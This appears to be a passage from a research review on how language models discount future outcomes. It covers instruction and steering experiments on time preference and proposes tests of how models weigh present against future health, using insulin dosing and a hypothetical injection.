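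### Changing a model's time preference

To follow a patient's own time preferences, a system must be able to adjust how it weighs time when she describes those preferences. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether a simple instruction could cause such an adjustment. They told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then showed each a list of eight choices between sums of about 20 cents a few weeks apart. Each model had to identify the question at which it would first switch to the later payment. They converted each answer into a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

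Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, changed their answers by close to the full range of 0.33. Both were designed to reason before answering. GPT-4o discounted slightly more, not less, when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and others gave widely varying answers to the same question. The two responsive models also waited longer when told to act as a finance minister, and less when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling them they were people in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference.

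A model may have failed to respond because the task was confusing. It had to work through eight choices and reply with only a single number, and many of these models did not reason at length before answering. The stakes were also tiny, and few people would change their plans over a cent, however future-oriented they were. Still, a designer cannot assume that a model will give more weight to a patient's later health just because the patient says it matters to her.

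A researcher with access to a model's internal workings can also try to change its time preference directly. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the numbers from layer 26 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to tell, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether a text favoured the short or the long term. They then calculated a direction that separates the two kinds of text and added it to the model's numbers while it was running. This method, called steering, had its strongest effect at layers 19 to 22 and at best multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

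When the model wrote freely, steering it one way produced advice about dealing with urgent problems first, and steering it the other way produced advice about long-term strategy. At higher strengths, its writing deteriorated. The researchers call the evidence for steering "suggestive". A further limitation for a medical system is that the strength of the steering has no unit that corresponds to years or to w. A designer could make the model favour the long term more often, but could not use this method to set its discount rate at 1.5 per cent. She also would not know whether the model gave more weight to later harms or only used the language of planning more.

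### Why choices about money say little about health

All of these experiments used money, and almost all involved gains. People treat gains differently from losses, and money differently from illness, but nobody knows whether language models do. A model trained on human writing might have learned people's different attitudes to money and illness, or it might apply a general rule about interest to both.

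GPT-4's explanations for preferring money sooner also included reasons that do not apply to the pain in the running example. Goli and Singh sorted the explanations by topic and found that they were mostly about other investments, urgent needs, and the risk that something might go wrong. Risk came up more often as the delay grew. If those explanations reflect how the model chose, part of the 119 per cent comes from forecasting rather than pure time preference.

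It is unclear whose preferences these experiments measure, because GPT-4 was playing a survey participant and has no expenses of its own. A patient needs to know how the model weighs time when it advises someone else, which could be different. Ross and colleagues found that, with gambles, GPT-4 showed a different attitude to losses when it played a teenager or a pensioner than when it advised people of those ages. They did not repeat the comparison for delays.

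### Judgments about health

No published study appears to have directly tested how language models trade present health against future health. Cheng and colleagues came close in an experiment with synthetic cancer patients, but they asked GPT-4 to predict each patient's choice rather than recommend one.

Insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes involves a very similar trade-off. People with the condition take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin can make glucose fall so low that they become confused or lose consciousness within hours. Too little leaves it high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Chandak and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models judge glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes.

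Such judgments can show which danger a model ranks as worse without showing why. Suppose a model ranks a week with some high glucose readings above a week with one dangerous low. It may be giving less weight to damage that is years away. Or it may weight later harms equally and estimate that one dangerous low does more harm than a few high readings. That estimate is plausible, because damage from high glucose builds up slowly and a single week adds little. A researcher would need the model's estimate of each harm, as well as its ranking, to tell the two explanations apart.

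The designer of a learning system for insulin doses could penalize every high glucose reading immediately to account for the damage it will do later. The system would then protect the patient's eyes even if its discount factor, γ, were very low. But the size of the penalty would depend on a judgment about how much blindness in 20 years matters today, and someone who inspected only γ would miss that judgment.

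Preventive care also requires weighing early harms against later benefits. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) have examined how far language models' advice agrees with US preventive guidelines. This is useful to measure because a model that departs from the guidelines may be missing evidence. But a model can repeat a guideline without weighing anything. For example, it can give the right age for a first mammogram without taking into account how long screening takes to save lives. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the model might be out of date, misjudge the benefit, or count false alarms more heavily than the experts did. A better test of how models weigh time would use patients the guidelines do not cover and change only the delay.

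The injection could serve as such a test. A researcher would give the model the facts of the running example, including that the patient will certainly live the 30 years, and then vary the severity of the illness to find the point at which the model starts to recommend the injection. To find out whether the model keeps to its plans, she would repeat the questions with the injection due in ten years and the illness 30 years after that. The different ways of weighing time predict different answers:

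| How the model weighs time | Illness needed to justify an injection today | Illness needed to justify an injection in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Later harms count equally | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Constant rate of 3.5% a year | 2.8 units | 2.8 units |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 a year | 4 units | 2.5 units |

If the model follows the patient's own time preferences, these figures should change when the researcher changes the patient's stated attitude to the future, but not when the researcher changes only the patient's language or the order of the options. The researcher should also describe the benefit once as avoiding an illness and once as gaining healthy years.

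The hardest part would be getting the model to apply the assumptions. Even if the prompt states that a patient will certainly live another 30 years, the model may still factor in the chance that she will die sooner, as a sensible doctor would. Its answers would then mix survival weighting with time preference. The researcher could check for this by asking the model how likely the patient is to be alive when the illness is due, and comparing its advice for patients aged 30 and 60. If the stated facts are otherwise the same but the older patient needs a worse illness to justify the injection, the model is probably still using its own survival forecast.
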